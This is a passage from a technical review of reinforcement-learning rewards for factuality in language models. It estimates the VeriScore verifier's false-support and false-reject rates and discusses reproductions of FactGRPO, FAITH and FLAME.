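When Amatya and colleagues ran the scoring twice on the same responses, the two runs produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. The extractor sometimes counted bare song titles as claims, or counted one statement twice when the wording changed slightly. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) had already found that FActScore depends on how the text is split into claims. The paper recommends dropping any extracted statement that the original text does not support. Doing so would remove invented claims but not duplicates.

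The choice of K changed F1@K more than any of the gains on the benchmark. For the same biographies, raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K from 0.442 to 0.331 and FactGRPO's from 0.464 to 0.347. The two values of K were medians from different pools of models.

Changing the evidence had an even larger effect. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that answered at length. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The ranking also changed, and FactGRPO became significantly *more* precise than the untrained model. The lack of a clear winner therefore depends partly on which evidence is used.

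### Estimating the verifier's error rates

Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted. They saw the same kind of evidence as the verifier but not its verdicts. Both judged that 24 of the items were not claims. Where they agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected.

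These percentages are not the error rates a and b, which start from the true label and not from the verdict. Converting them requires the share of claims that the verifier accepts in normal use. Take 1,000 biography claims and assume it accepts 35%, the untrained model's average precision:

| | Supported according to people | Not supported according to people |
|---|---|---|
| 350 accepted | 339.5 | 10.5 |
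| 650 rejected | 227.5 | 422.5 |
| Total | 567 | 433 |

The false-support rate a is 10.5/433, or about 0.02, and the false-reject rate b is 227.5/567, or about 0.40, so the signal factor J is about 0.58. With 62% accepted, as on Alpaca-Fact, the same calculation gives a ≈ 0.07, b ≈ 0.18 and J ≈ 0.75.

The 35% and 62% are averages over answers, so short and long answers count equally. Pooling all the claims raises the accepted shares to 43% and 68%. The estimates then become a ≈ 0.03 and b ≈ 0.32 for biographies, and a ≈ 0.09 and b ≈ 0.15 for Alpaca-Fact.

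The calculation assumes that the 97% and 65% figures apply equally to both kinds of prompt. The gap between the two pairs of estimates follows entirely from this assumption, so it is not evidence that the verifier works better on Alpaca-Fact. The sample also contained equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims, unlike normal answers, and excluding disagreements probably removed the hardest cases. Judging by the published agreement figures, the estimate of a is based on only about four wrongly accepted claims. The labels record whether the evidence supported a claim, not whether it was true.

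Other verifiers err in the opposite direction. Song and colleagues' figures gave a ≈ 0.40 and b ≈ 0.04 for their GPT-4o version of VeriScore. A human check in *VeriFastScore* found errors in 8.5% of that system's verdicts, and 76% of those errors were claims wrongly marked as supported. Developers therefore have to measure a and b for the exact verifier they train with.

### What strict and lenient verifiers do to each reward

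The strict biography estimate and the lenient estimate from Song and colleagues' figures have almost the same J (0.58 and 0.56), but they affect most rewards very differently. The table applies the earlier formulas to the rounded rates and assumes independent errors.

| Reward and quantity | Perfect | a = 0.02, b = 0.40 | a = 0.07, b = 0.18 | a = 0.40, b = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: reported size of a true 10-point gap | 10 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
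| Count: credit for a true claim | 1 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Count: credit for a false claim | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| F1@20: true claims needed to reach the target | 20 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Precision with log count (λ = 0.1): break-even probability | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| All-or-nothing: chance that 10 true claims pass | 100% | 0.6% | 14% | 66% |
| FSPO: average push on a true claim | +1 | +0.20 | +0.64 | +0.92 |
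| FSPO: average push on a false claim | −1 | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.20 |

The break-even row is for a long answer in which half the claims are true, and the FSPO rows are in units of |A|.

Under a count reward, a strict verifier removes most of the credit for false claims, so inventing facts adds little reward. Under F1@20, an answer with no errors needs about 33 claims before the verifier accepts 20, which encourages longer answers and leaves more room for filler. An all-or-nothing rule that judges each claim separately becomes almost useless with a strict verifier, which supports Binary RAR's choice to look only for contradictions.

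FSPO would discourage false claims almost at full strength but barely reinforce true ones. If a rejected claim counts as contradicted, 65% of the claims in an average biography would be discouraged, although people found support for 57% of the claims. BALTO's balanced rule would still push in the right direction on average, because J is positive. But if all claims had the same number of tokens, about 35% of its penalties would fall on supported claims.

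A precision reward loses only signal strength, as long as the strictness is uniform.

### How much the missing gains count against the methods

The result is weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' full method. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained LoRA adapters instead of updating the whole model as the original run did. They kept the original learning rate of one millionth, although adapters usually need a higher one. The average reward hardly changed, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the model may have learned very little. Before evaluating the model, they had predicted a gain far below the published one.

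But the short run does not explain the whole gap. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the supervised stage alone raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the examples Chen's team released and measured almost no change on the common benchmark, from 35.1% to 35.3%. The untrained model also scored higher in their evaluation than in Chen's, which suggests that the two evaluations differed in more than training. With a J of 0.58, a true gain of five points would appear as about three, which makes a modest improvement harder to detect.

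The other methods also had handicaps. FAITH ran without its final stage, which corrects answers using retrieved passages. In the original set-up, its reinforcement learning also used only 10,000 of the 93,904 training prompts. FLAME's supervised examples on the common benchmark came partly from an older 70-billion-parameter model, although the method is meant to use the trained model's own answers. Amatya and colleagues ran each method's training only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

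A separate rerun in *Only Say What You Know* also did not reproduce Chen and colleagues' gain in precision. For Llama-3.1-8B, the higher F1 came from recall, which rose from 67.7% to 80.6%, while average precision barely changed. On the hard Factory prompts, recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4%, but precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. This rerun is not an exact test of the original recipe either, because it used different training prompts and a GPT-5 verifier for evaluation.
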